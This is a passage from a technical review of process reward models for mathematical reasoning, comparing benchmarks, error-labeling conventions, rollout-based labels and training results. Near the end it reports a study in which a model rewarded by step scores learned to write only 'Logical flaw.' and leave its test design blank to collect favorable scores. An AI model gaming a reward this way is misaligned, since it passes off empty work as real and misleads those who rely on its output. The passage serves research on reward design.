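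Pandit and colleagues obtained the first error either by asking the model for it directly, as in the table, or by asking the model to label every step and taking the first one it marked wrong. The second method raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. They suspect that labeling every step makes a model look more closely, which helps only if the model is good enough to judge the steps.

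The second method takes both the verdict on the solution and the location of the error from the same set of labels, so it can distinguish errors that a checker placed at the wrong step from errors that it missed. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Checker | Flawed solutions (158): named the first error | Flawed: marked a different step first | Flawed: found no error | Error-free solutions (42): rejected |
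|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 107 | 41 | 10 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 62 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 45 | 32 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 | 55 | 65 | 1 |

GPT-5 failed to identify the first error in 51 flawed solutions, but it still judged 41 of them to be flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B located the same number of errors, but GPT-OSS-120B accepted more than twice as many flawed solutions. GPT-OSS-120B still has a slightly higher first-error score (64.8 versus 62.8) because it raised fewer false alarms.

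### What happens after the first error

Benchmarks also differ in how they label errors carried forward. ProcessBench stops before them, and Hard2Verify marks them wrong.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach, meant for long reasoning in which models often correct themselves. It labels a step after a mistake as wrong if the step builds on the mistake, but correct if the step fixes it or starts a new approach without errors.

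Suppose the right value of x is 3 and a model writes five steps:

| Step | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | *Beyond the First Error* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the equation properly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Concludes that x = 2 | First error | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 3. Calculates 2x + 1 = 5 | No label | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 4. Substitutes 2, sees that it fails, corrects x to 3 | No label | Probably correct | Correct |
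| 5. Calculates 2x + 1 = 7 | No label | Probably correct | Correct |

(The Hard2Verify instructions don't discuss corrections, so those two entries are a reading of its general rule.)

None of these rules gives credit for step 3, although its arithmetic is valid for the value it uses. Even Yang and colleagues don't judge later steps entirely on their own merits. The separate label for accumulation errors described earlier would record that step 3 is valid apart from its premise.

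The same result can count as a success under one rule and a failure under another. Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on solutions that all ended in the right answer. Some were correct throughout, while others contained a mistake that the model later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's accuracy was 98% on the fully correct solutions and 88% on the corrected ones. For Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on rollout labels, accuracy fell from 79% to 27%.

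Yang and colleagues treat this fall as a weakness, apparently because they think a PRM should accept a solution that ends correctly. But a solution with a corrected mistake still has a first error, so a PRM that rejected it for that mistake would be right under ProcessBench's rule.

In Hard2Verify, the rule about dependent steps also affects how much each mistake counts. The 158 flawed solutions contain 780 incorrect steps, or about five each, and many of these presumably follow from an earlier error. A checker that finds the original mistake gets credit at the dependent steps only if it also traces the consequences, rather than judging each later step in isolation. An early mistake in a long proof can therefore count for more in the step-labeling score than several separate mistakes near the end.

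### Why one reward model fell from 78 to 37

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems, stricter labels and larger steps, and any or all of these could explain the 41-point drop.

Difficulty certainly explains some of the difference in scores. ProcessBench applies the same rule and formatting procedure to all four groups of problems, and scores fall as the problems get harder. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-72B scored 9 points below its average across the benchmark, and a 7B PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 12 points below its average. The problems in Hard2Verify are harder still.

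The solutions also came from stronger models, whose mistakes seem to be subtler. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors.

At least 13 points of the drop must come from something other than disagreement about where the errors are. Even when any objection to a flawed solution counts as a success, the PRM scores 64.9 on Hard2Verify, 13 points below its ProcessBench score, which required identifying the exact step.

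Its published percentages fit a set of 82 flawed solutions and 18 error-free ones. If that was the set, it correctly identified the first error in 23 flawed solutions, marked a different step as the first error in 41, and found no error in the other 18. It also rejected 8 of the 18 error-free solutions.

A stricter labeling rule should make a lenient checker miss more errors, since annotators mark steps wrong for gaps that the checker would accept. Llama 3.3 70B is an extreme example. It scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where it accepted 41 of the 42 error-free solutions and located 2 of the 158 errors.

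The instructions may have contributed. Annotators had to reject unjustified claims, but the prompt Pandit and colleagues gave models for finding the first error doesn't mention missing justification. It defines a wrong step as one with mathematical errors, logical inconsistencies or a dependence on earlier errors. A model could follow that prompt and still disagree with the annotators.

The prompt also doesn't mention the convention that annotators mark the last step wrong when a proof as a whole misses a case. Suppose a proof splits the real numbers into positive and negative and omits zero. A checker that marks the step with the incomplete split as wrong gets no credit, even though its answer is sensible.

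Still, some of the accepted steps would be wrong under any rule, even a lenient one. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions are equal at a single point and then treated them as identical polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B approved this invalid inference.

Strictness explains the PRM's results less convincingly. The error-free solutions in Hard2Verify had satisfied strict annotators, so a lenient checker should accept them easily, yet the PRM rejected 8 of 18. But Pandit and colleagues had to choose a cutoff for turning the PRM's scores into verdicts. A cutoff that catches more errors also causes more false alarms, so stricter labels could have raised both. Eighteen solutions are also too few to estimate the rejection rate precisely.

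They chose the cutoff using 100 of the benchmark's own solutions. This should have helped the PRM, although they were trying to balance its performance on all three tasks, not just on the first error.

The number of steps explains little, since Hard2Verify solutions average 9.3 steps and flawed solutions in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench average 8.6. But the steps could differ in size. In Hard2Verify, the models that wrote the proofs also marked the steps, while ProcessBench used a separate model to redo the paragraph breaks. If each Hard2Verify step contains more reasoning, the PRM has more to check before it gives a score. Removing the densest solutions would have reduced that effect. A direct test would divide the same proofs into steps in two ways and run the PRM on both versions.

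The published results aren't enough to determine how much of the 41 points each cause explains. The evidence is strongest for harder problems and subtler mistakes, and stricter labels probably matter most for models that accept almost everything.

The PRM's score of 37.3 is poor but much better than chance. Pandit and colleagues describe it as well below random guessing, which they assume would score 50. That figure is right for a yes-or-no question but not for naming a step. A checker that flips a coin to decide whether a nine-step solution has an error, then picks a step at random, accepts half of the error-free solutions and locates about 6% of errors, which gives it a score of 10.

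### Early, exact, late or missed

Yeadon and colleagues recorded the direction of each miss, which the standard score ignores. Eight models checked the physics solutions without a reference answer. The table shows their results on the 107 solutions with an error.

| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Flagged a step before the first error | 14.7% |
| Flagged the exact step | 26.1% |
| Flagged a step after the first error | 20.9% |
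| Flagged nothing | 38.3% |

When a checker flagged an error in a flawed solution, it identified the right step about 42% of the time. Wrong flags came after the error more often than before it, as Wang and colleagues would expect if errors often become visible only through their consequences. But there could be a simpler explanation, because if most errors come in the first half of a solution, even a random flag is more likely to be late than early.

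The checkers behind these averages performed very differently. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97.2% of flawed solutions but also 92.2% of clean ones, while Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of flawed solutions and only 3.9% of clean ones.

Neighboring steps were often both defensible as the first error, so Yeadon and colleagues also counted answers within one step of the label as correct. This raised the success rate by 11.1 percentage points, but it also raised the rate expected from random placement by 13.6 points. After a correction for chance that works like kappa, the two scores were almost identical, at 0.199 for the exact step and 0.201 within one step. The checkers' low scores therefore weren't mainly due to near misses.

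Ambiguous labels may have lowered the scores somewhat. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the model debate and the final label all gave the same step, the checkers located 38.2% of errors instead of 26.1%. But those errors may simply have been easier to see.

Giving the checkers the correct final answer helped them detect errors more than it helped them locate errors. The share of errors they missed fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, and they identified the exact step 37.9% of the time. Late flags, which mark a step after the first error, rose to 34.7%. A checker can tell from a wrong final answer that the solution contains a mistake, but it still has to find the step where the mistake occurs.

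ProcessBench may also be easier than Hard2Verify because nearly 90% of its problems have a short answer, so a strong model can solve the problem itself and compare answers. Most Hard2Verify problems ask for proofs, so there is usually no answer to compare.

### High scores and disputed labels

Later results on these benchmarks are hard to compare. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested their method only on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. Their best result, with DeepSeek-V3.2, works out to a score of about 87, below o1-mini's 93.2 on the same problems in 2024. Barkallah and colleagues used Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini, but reported step-level precision and recall, and how often the checker found every error in a proof. Neither study shows how the strongest models of 2026 would score.

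A score of 100 isn't a realistic target, because experts often disagree with the final label. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues collected judgments on each solution until three experts agreed. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions needed 3.79 experts on average, so about 79% of the individual judgments (3 out of 3.79) matched the label. The table gives the same estimate for each group and compares it with o1-mini.

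| Flawed solutions from | Expert judgments that match the label | o1-mini answers that match the label |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87% | 88.9% |
| MATH | 84% | 83.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 81% | 80.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 79% | 74.8% |

The comparison favors the experts, who had reference solutions and whose votes determined the labels. It also leaves out the discarded solutions. Even so, o1-mini was close to a typical expert on three of the four groups.

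Beyond that level, a higher score may not mean better checking. Suppose two steps are equally defensible as the first error in 20% of flawed solutions. A checker that correctly identifies every error, but chooses at random between equally defensible steps, would match 90% of the labels. It could do better only by predicting which step the annotators preferred. A model could learn those preferences from other labels by similar annotators without getting better at mathematics.

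Incorrect labels also limit what these benchmarks can measure. Zheng and colleagues warn that some of their labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems. Nie and colleagues' re-examination of Hard2Verify, described earlier, found errors in five of the 42 solutions labeled error-free. A perfect checker would reject those five, so under the original labels it would get only 88% of that group right. Its overall score would be at most about 94, even if it located every labeled error. GPT-5 rejected six of the 42, and some of those rejections may have been correct.

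## What do ambiguous step labels do to models trained on them?

A PRM learns to predict the labels in its training data, including the labels given to doubtful steps. It tends to give such steps middling scores if the labelers treated them inconsistently, but if they always treated them the same way, it learns that convention as part of what makes a step correct. In experiments so far, the source of the labels has greatly affected how well PRMs locate errors, but only slightly affected how often they pick a solution with the right final answer.

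### How a PRM learns from labels

Most PRMs start as ordinary language models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, took Qwen models trained for mathematics and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. At the end of each step, the model gives a score p between 0 and 1. (Other projects train the model to write "+" or "−" after each step and use the probability of "+" as the score.)

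Let y be 1 for a step labeled correct and 0 for a step labeled wrong. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, added up over all steps:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose the training data contains many steps that look alike to the model, such as unproved claims that a sequence is increasing and bounded, and labelers accepted 70% of them. The average loss on these steps is lowest when the model scores each one 0.7. The model would also learn to give 0.7 to a type of calculation that is wrong 30% of the time, so the score doesn't distinguish a disputed step from an error-prone one.

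Random labeling mistakes do limited harm. If 2% of labels are flipped at random, the best score for an obviously sound step drops from 1 to 0.98, and the best score for an obviously false one rises from 0 to 0.02. Every score moves toward the middle, but sound steps still rank above false ones.

A consistent labeling habit can change how a model ranks steps. OpenAI told PRM800K labelers to reject true steps that took pencil and paper to check, so a PRM trained on those labels should learn to give terse but true steps low scores. More data labeled the same way would only make it more confident in those scores.

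Where a labeler marks the first error also determines which steps the model is trained on. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first incorrect one to avoid confusing the model. Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution is at step 6. A labeler who marks step 5 instead gives a sound step a negative label and removes the real error from the training data. One who marks step 7 gives the real error a positive label. On hard problems, qualified graders name the same first wrong step only about half the time, so both mistakes are likely to be common.

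### From step scores to a solution score

Multiplying step scores to rank whole solutions penalizes those with more steps. If a PRM gives every step 0.98, a solution split into five steps scores 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, while the same solution split into twenty steps scores 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67.

This wouldn't happen if the scores were exact probabilities of correctness, because smaller steps would get higher scores. Twenty steps would need about 0.995 each to give the same product as five steps at 0.98. But if 2% of the training labels were flipped at random, a well-fitted model won't score any step above 0.98, however small and obvious it is. Multiplying the scores then counts the label noise as a risk of error at every step.

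Multiplying step scores penalizes longer solutions, and this can change which solution ranks first. A five-step solution with four steps at 0.98 and one doubtful step at 0.75 scores 0.69, which beats a sound twenty-step solution with every step at 0.98, which scores 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead would favor the sound solution, by 0.98 to 0.75. Length also affects the minimum, though, because if scores vary a little at random, the lowest of twenty will usually be lower than the lowest of five.

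### How rollout labels work

Human step labels are expensive, so many projects use rollout labels instead. These projects measure a step's success rate, which is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and use a rule to turn that rate into a label.

Suppose a solution has four steps and the first mistake is in step 3. A model writes eight continuations after each step.

| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Success rate | Label if one right answer is enough | Label if the success rate must not fall |
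|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound | 6 | 0.75 | Positive | Positive |
| 2. Sound | 5 | 0.625 | Positive | Negative |
| 3. First mistake | 1 | 0.125 | Positive | Negative |
| 4. Builds on the mistake | 0 | 0 | Negative | Negative |

(Step 1 has no earlier step to compare with, so in the last column it only needs a success rate of at least 0.5.)

Both rules misplace the error. The lenient rule puts it at step 4, because one continuation recovered from the mistake. The strict rule puts it at step 2, where the count fell from 6 to 5, a drop that could easily be chance.

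A hard label is either positive or negative. A soft label is the success rate itself, so step 2 would be labeled 0.625. This number is not partial credit for the reasoning in step 2, which is entirely sound, or the share of graders who would accept it.

The lenient rule also depends heavily on the model that generates the continuations. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of recovering, the step has a 57% chance of getting a positive label, because only one of eight continuations needs to succeed. A sound step in a hard problem has the same 57% chance if the model can finish the problem from there only 10% of the time, so the rule can't distinguish the two steps. With sixteen continuations instead of eight, both chances rise to 81%, so the labels become more lenient even though the solution is the same.

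### Unsound steps with good success rates

Several kinds of bad step can still have a high success rate.

A true but unjustified step is the simplest case. In the earlier example of a sequence that converges to 2, a model that asserts convergence without proving it can still solve the quadratic equation and get 2 every time, so the rollout label will be positive even though the central argument is missing.

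A lucky guess works in the same way. If a solution includes a guess halfway through that the answer is probably 12, and 12 is correct, most continuations may end with 12 without deriving it.

Two errors can also cancel. Suppose a model should calculate 6 × 7 − 30 = 12. It writes 6 × 7 = 48, then subtracts 36 instead of 30 in the next step, which also gives 12. Most continuations from the first mistake will probably fail, but nearly all those from the second should succeed. A rule that rewards a rising success rate would therefore give the second mistake a high reward.

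Zhang and colleagues distinguish a reward model, which scores whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Training a PRM on rollout labels makes it partly a value model, which affects how to combine its scores. Suppose the success rates in a good solution are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1. Multiplying them gives the solution a score of 0.24, even though the answer is certain to be right by the end.

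The last step's score already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues tested several PRMs and found that the last score worked best for those trained on rollout labels, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for those trained on labels from people or a judging model.

### Where to set the cutoff

Zhang and colleagues varied the success rate that rollouts from a step must reach for the step to be labeled correct, trying cutoffs from 1/8 to 7/8. Performance got worse as the cutoff rose, both at choosing final answers and at locating errors. They recommend the most lenient rule, which accepts a step if any continuation succeeds. A fixed cutoff probably fails because it doesn't adjust for problem difficulty. If a model solves a problem only three times in eight from the start, a cutoff of one half will mark sound steps wrong.

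A progress threshold compares the success rate after each step with the rate before it. Xiong and colleagues point out that the lenient rule gives the same positive label to a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. They trained judging models on ordinary rollout labels and on two kinds of progress label. One used the ratio between successive success rates, and the other added a bonus to the current success rate for improving the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed.

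A 7B judge that reasons in writing before each verdict scored 53.8 on ProcessBench when trained on the ordinary labels, and 60.5 and 61.9 when trained on the progress labels. The progress labels therefore improved how well it located errors, not only final answers. With a 1.5B judge, the three scores were between 34.8 and 36.2, and progress labels gave no consistent advantage.

Cutoffs also change the balance between positive and negative labels. Xiong and colleagues normally trained on equal numbers of each. When they left one set of labels unbalanced, at 56.5% positive, the 7B judge's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because it accepted too many steps. A rule that gives most doubtful steps the same label could have a similar effect, unless the researchers rebalance the data afterward.

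A later experiment varied the progress threshold. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, trained models to write tests for faulty programs. A successful test needs an input on which the program fails and the correct output for that input. The model analyzes the bug, designs the test and then predicts the output. Each of these three stages counts as one step, even if it contains several inferences.

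Gan and colleagues labeled a step positive if its success rate over eight continuations was at least ε times the rate before the step. They trained a PRM for each value of ε and used it to guide a search in which the generating model proposed continuations and the PRM selected which to keep. The table shows the number of successful tests on 437 tasks, calculated from the published percentages.

| ε | Successful tests |
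|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 1.1 | 61 |

The same generating model succeeded on 48 tasks without a PRM, so the most lenient labels were almost useless. With eight continuations and ε = 0.9, a step is positive only if the number of successes doesn't fall, since even a drop from 8 to 7 is too much. At ε = 1.1 the number has to rise, so a step that begins with eight successes out of eight can never be positive. Gan and colleagues chose 0.9, but it beat 0.8 by only two tasks, and the test measures final success rather than whether the PRM finds faulty steps.

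A threshold of 0.9 also makes labels very noisy. If a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 50%, the number of successes out of eight will be lower after the step than before it 40% of the time, by chance alone. The rule would then mark the step negative, so these labels need a further check.

Soft labels avoid a cutoff, but they keep the noise in the success rates. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between hard and soft labels on 3 million solutions. After they filtered out solutions with doubtful labels, leaving 1.5 million, hard labels were substantially better. They suggest soft labels hurt training by giving fully correct steps values below 1, and that eight continuations are too few for a good estimate. When the true success rate is 0.5, the typical error with eight continuations is about 0.18.

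### Labels from people, models and rollouts

In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained 7B PRMs on labels from all three sources. They labeled 860,000 solutions using rollouts, and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge the steps of the same solutions. They also used PRM800K and an older set of rollout labels, Math-Shepherd.

They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions to problems from seven mathematics benchmarks.

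| Training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench: grade school | ProcessBench: Omni-MATH | ProcessBench: average | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (new) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

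Human labels were best for locating errors, despite being the smallest set. They were also better on olympiad problems, even though PRM800K covers only the easier MATH problems. The new rollout labels were slightly better for choosing final answers, but the four models differed by only 1.6 points on that task. None of the models beat a majority vote over the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

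The results on easy and hard problems fit how rollouts work. On grade-school problems, a model can usually solve the problem from a correct step and usually fails from a wrong one, so its success rate is a fair guide to whether the step is correct. On olympiad problems, it often fails even from a correct step. The PRM trained on the new rollout labels accepted only 54.4% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.4% for the PRM trained on the judging model's labels.

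Choosing final answers can also reward a PRM for missing errors. If a solution has a faulty step but the right answer, a PRM that marks it down may cause a wrong solution to be chosen instead. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd found the error in 3.8% of them, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. (These are averages over the four groups of problems.)

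They also found that four of the released PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were acting partly as answer checkers.

Only the comparison between the new rollout labels and the judging model's labels uses the same solutions. PRM800K has different problems, and its solutions come from a different model. Its labels also follow a first-error convention much like ProcessBench's, which could give it an advantage on that benchmark.

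Later results suggest that rollout labels did poorly partly because of how people used them. In August 2025, Xiong and colleagues reached 61.9 on ProcessBench using only rollout labels, with a progress rule and a judge that explains its verdicts, compared with 56.5 for PRM800K, although the models and training methods differ. The 2026 work on noise-aware learning also improved rollout labels by correcting them.

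### Leaving out disputed solutions

Zhang and colleagues got their best results by combining rollout labels with the judging model's labels. They kept a solution only if both sets of labels marked the same step as the first error, or neither marked an error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on the solutions they kept located errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judging model's labels.

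The two sources agree on every solution that passes the filter, so the filtered set is also a 40% subset of the judging model's labels. The other 60% therefore added little, even with that model's labels. Perhaps disputed solutions make poor training data, or perhaps 40% was enough. Training on a random 40% would help separate these explanations.

The filter scaled well. Zhang and colleagues trained their released 7B PRM on filtered labels, and it scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, so good error localization doesn't require human step labels.

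Gan and colleagues adopted the same idea with a stricter test. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge each step and kept a solution only if the model's verdict matched the rollout label on every step. This left 23,100 of 55,200 solutions, or 42%. With three steps per solution, that is about the share expected if the two methods agreed on 75% of steps and agreement was independent from step to step.

They also inspected 450 step labels by hand, from 150 examples held out of training, and corrected 46 labels (10.2%). The PRM agreed with the corrected labels 77.1% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the original automatic labels, so label errors probably explain only part of the PRM's mistakes. The true rate of label errors may be above 10%, because reviewers can be inclined to leave existing labels alone.

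Filtering out disputed steps leaves a PRM with no training on how to score them, and these tests can't measure that weakness. ProcessBench also discarded the solutions on which its experts couldn't agree, so a model could do well in both training and testing without ever scoring an ambiguous step.

Agreement between automatic methods also differs from agreement between people. Rollouts and a judging model can disagree over a step that any mathematician would accept, because the continuations were unlucky or the judge made a mistake, and they can agree on a step that experts would dispute. None of these experiments compares a PRM trained on steps that human graders disputed with one trained on steps they agreed about. Researchers would need several human labels per step to make that comparison, and could then also use the share of graders who accepted a step as a soft label.

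### Does training on smaller steps help?

If long steps combine good and bad inferences, smaller steps should produce more informative labels. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of this in *ToolPRM*, using function calls. To look up the weather, for example, a model has to choose the right function and then fill in arguments such as the city and date.

They trained three reward models from the same base model and the same calls, changing only which labels they used:

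| Labels used in training | Correct verdicts on whole responses |
|---|---|
| Only whether the whole response is right | 98.39% |
| Also function names and completed calls | 99.06% |
| Also each argument | 99.38% |

Adding labels for arguments reduced wrong verdicts by about a third, from 0.94% to 0.62%. The model with the finest labels also had the highest accuracy on individual steps, but that comparison is less informative because the three models judged different kinds of step, some easier than others. None of these figures measures how often a model identifies the first wrong step.

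Lin and colleagues then used the finest-grained reward model to guide a search. With a 7B generating model, this raised accuracy on a function-calling benchmark from 88.65% to 89.52%. Using the coarsest reward model to choose among complete responses gave 87.40%. The comparison left out the intermediate model and used different search methods, so it doesn't show how much the argument labels contributed.

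The labels in this experiment were unusually clean because a program compared every function name and argument with known correct answers. That may explain why the result differs from the earlier finding by Nath and colleagues, in which GPT-4o judged the parts of a step and the resulting labels led to worse choices than labels for whole steps. Smaller steps should help if each label is reliable, but they can also multiply the number of bad labels.

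*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides steps differently, ending one wherever the generating model had low confidence in the word or symbol it wrote. About 2% of words and symbols fall below the confidence cutoff. Only 2.7% of these points were line breaks, while 21% were inside mathematical formulas, so a step can end halfway through an equation. A person would struggle to label such a fragment, but rollouts can still be used to label it because the model only has to continue the text.

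Liu and colleagues compared their PRMs with two released ones, Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM, by using each to help a model choose its next word at uncertain points. On grade-school problems, the model alone answered 77.1% correctly. Their better PRM raised this to 79.5%, while Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM lowered it to 75.7% and 75.1%. On competition problems, their better PRM raised accuracy from 25.0% to 28.6%, while Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM raised it to 27.6% and 27.8%.

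These gains are in final answers and can't be attributed to the new steps alone, because the other PRMs learned from different data. Another of their tests suggests that exactly where a solution is cut matters little after training. When choosing the best of 64 solutions to a grade-school problem, their better PRM was right 90.5% of the time if it scored the solutions at uncertain points, and 90.2% if it scored them at five random points. Their other PRM did slightly better with random points.

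Xiong and colleagues instead trained on fewer, longer steps. Their main comparison doesn't test the effect of step length, because it compares their reasoning judge with an ordinary classifier that used the same steps. With one kind of progress label, the classifier scored 39.7 on ProcessBench and the judge scored 61.9. The improvement comes from how the judge was trained and from having it reason before it decides.

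They also used the judge to guide a model as it wrote solutions. If the judge rejected a step, the model discarded it and tried again, up to five times. Averaged over two sets of problems, the model got 57.4% of answers right on its own, 61.5% with the classifier and 63.2% with the reasoning judge. The reasoning judge was 22 points better than the classifier at locating errors, but using it improved final answers by less than two points more.

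*Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* describes training on merged steps first and the original steps later. A false claim in a merged step could then appear in a positive example early in training and a negative one later, so the model would have to learn that a label's meaning depends on the step's size.

### When step rewards fail

Training a model on step scores is harder than using them to choose among finished solutions, because the model can learn to exploit flaws in the scores. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a wide range of attempts at such training, with three model sizes and two datasets, and none were effective. The researchers divided solutions into steps by sentence, line break and explicit tag. They took rewards from a judging model, checks on intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty, and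 tried different ways of combining step rewards with a reward for the final answer.

When they did find a plausible reward, it was specific to one task, and a reward suited to linear algebra differed greatly from one suited to logical inference. The report is brief and gives no scores for each design, so it doesn't establish which part of the process failed. But the failures occurred across several ways of dividing the reasoning into steps, so a better division alone probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

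Experiments by Gan and colleagues show one way step rewards can go wrong. A model they trained to write tests succeeded on 110 of 437 tasks when it was rewarded only for the outcome. Adding the PRM's score to every attempt lowered this to 102. In one example, the model had learned to write only "Logical flaw." as its analysis and to leave the test design blank. Gan and colleagues suggest that the PRM, which was trained on meaningful steps, can give favorable scores to empty ones.

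Adding the PRM's score only when an attempt had already produced a successful test gave better results, and the model succeeded on 121 tasks. Combining the step scores into one reward for the whole attempt gave 117 successes with the minimum, 113 with the product, 108 with the average and 104 with the last score. The differences are small, but giving each step its own reward also beat outcome rewards on two other benchmarks and with a smaller model.

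These gains are also measured in final success, and they depended on a PRM built for one task with a fixed three-part format. This is compatible with the failures on deductive problems, where the researchers wanted a reward that would work across different kinds of reasoning. In the successful version, step scores also counted only after a program had confirmed the outcome, so a generous label could no longer make a failed attempt look good.
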